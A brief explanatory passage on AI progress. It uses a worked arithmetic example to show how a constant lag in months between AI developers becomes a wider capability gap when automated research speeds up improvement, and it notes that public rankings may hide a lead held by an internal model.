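The gap in ability between two developers can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If AI improves by 1 point a month, a follower that is four months behind trails by 4 points. If automated research raises that rate to 3 points a month for everyone, the same lag means a gap of 12 points. If a developer kept its best model for its own research, public rankings might still show several companies close together, because they include only models that outsiders can test.
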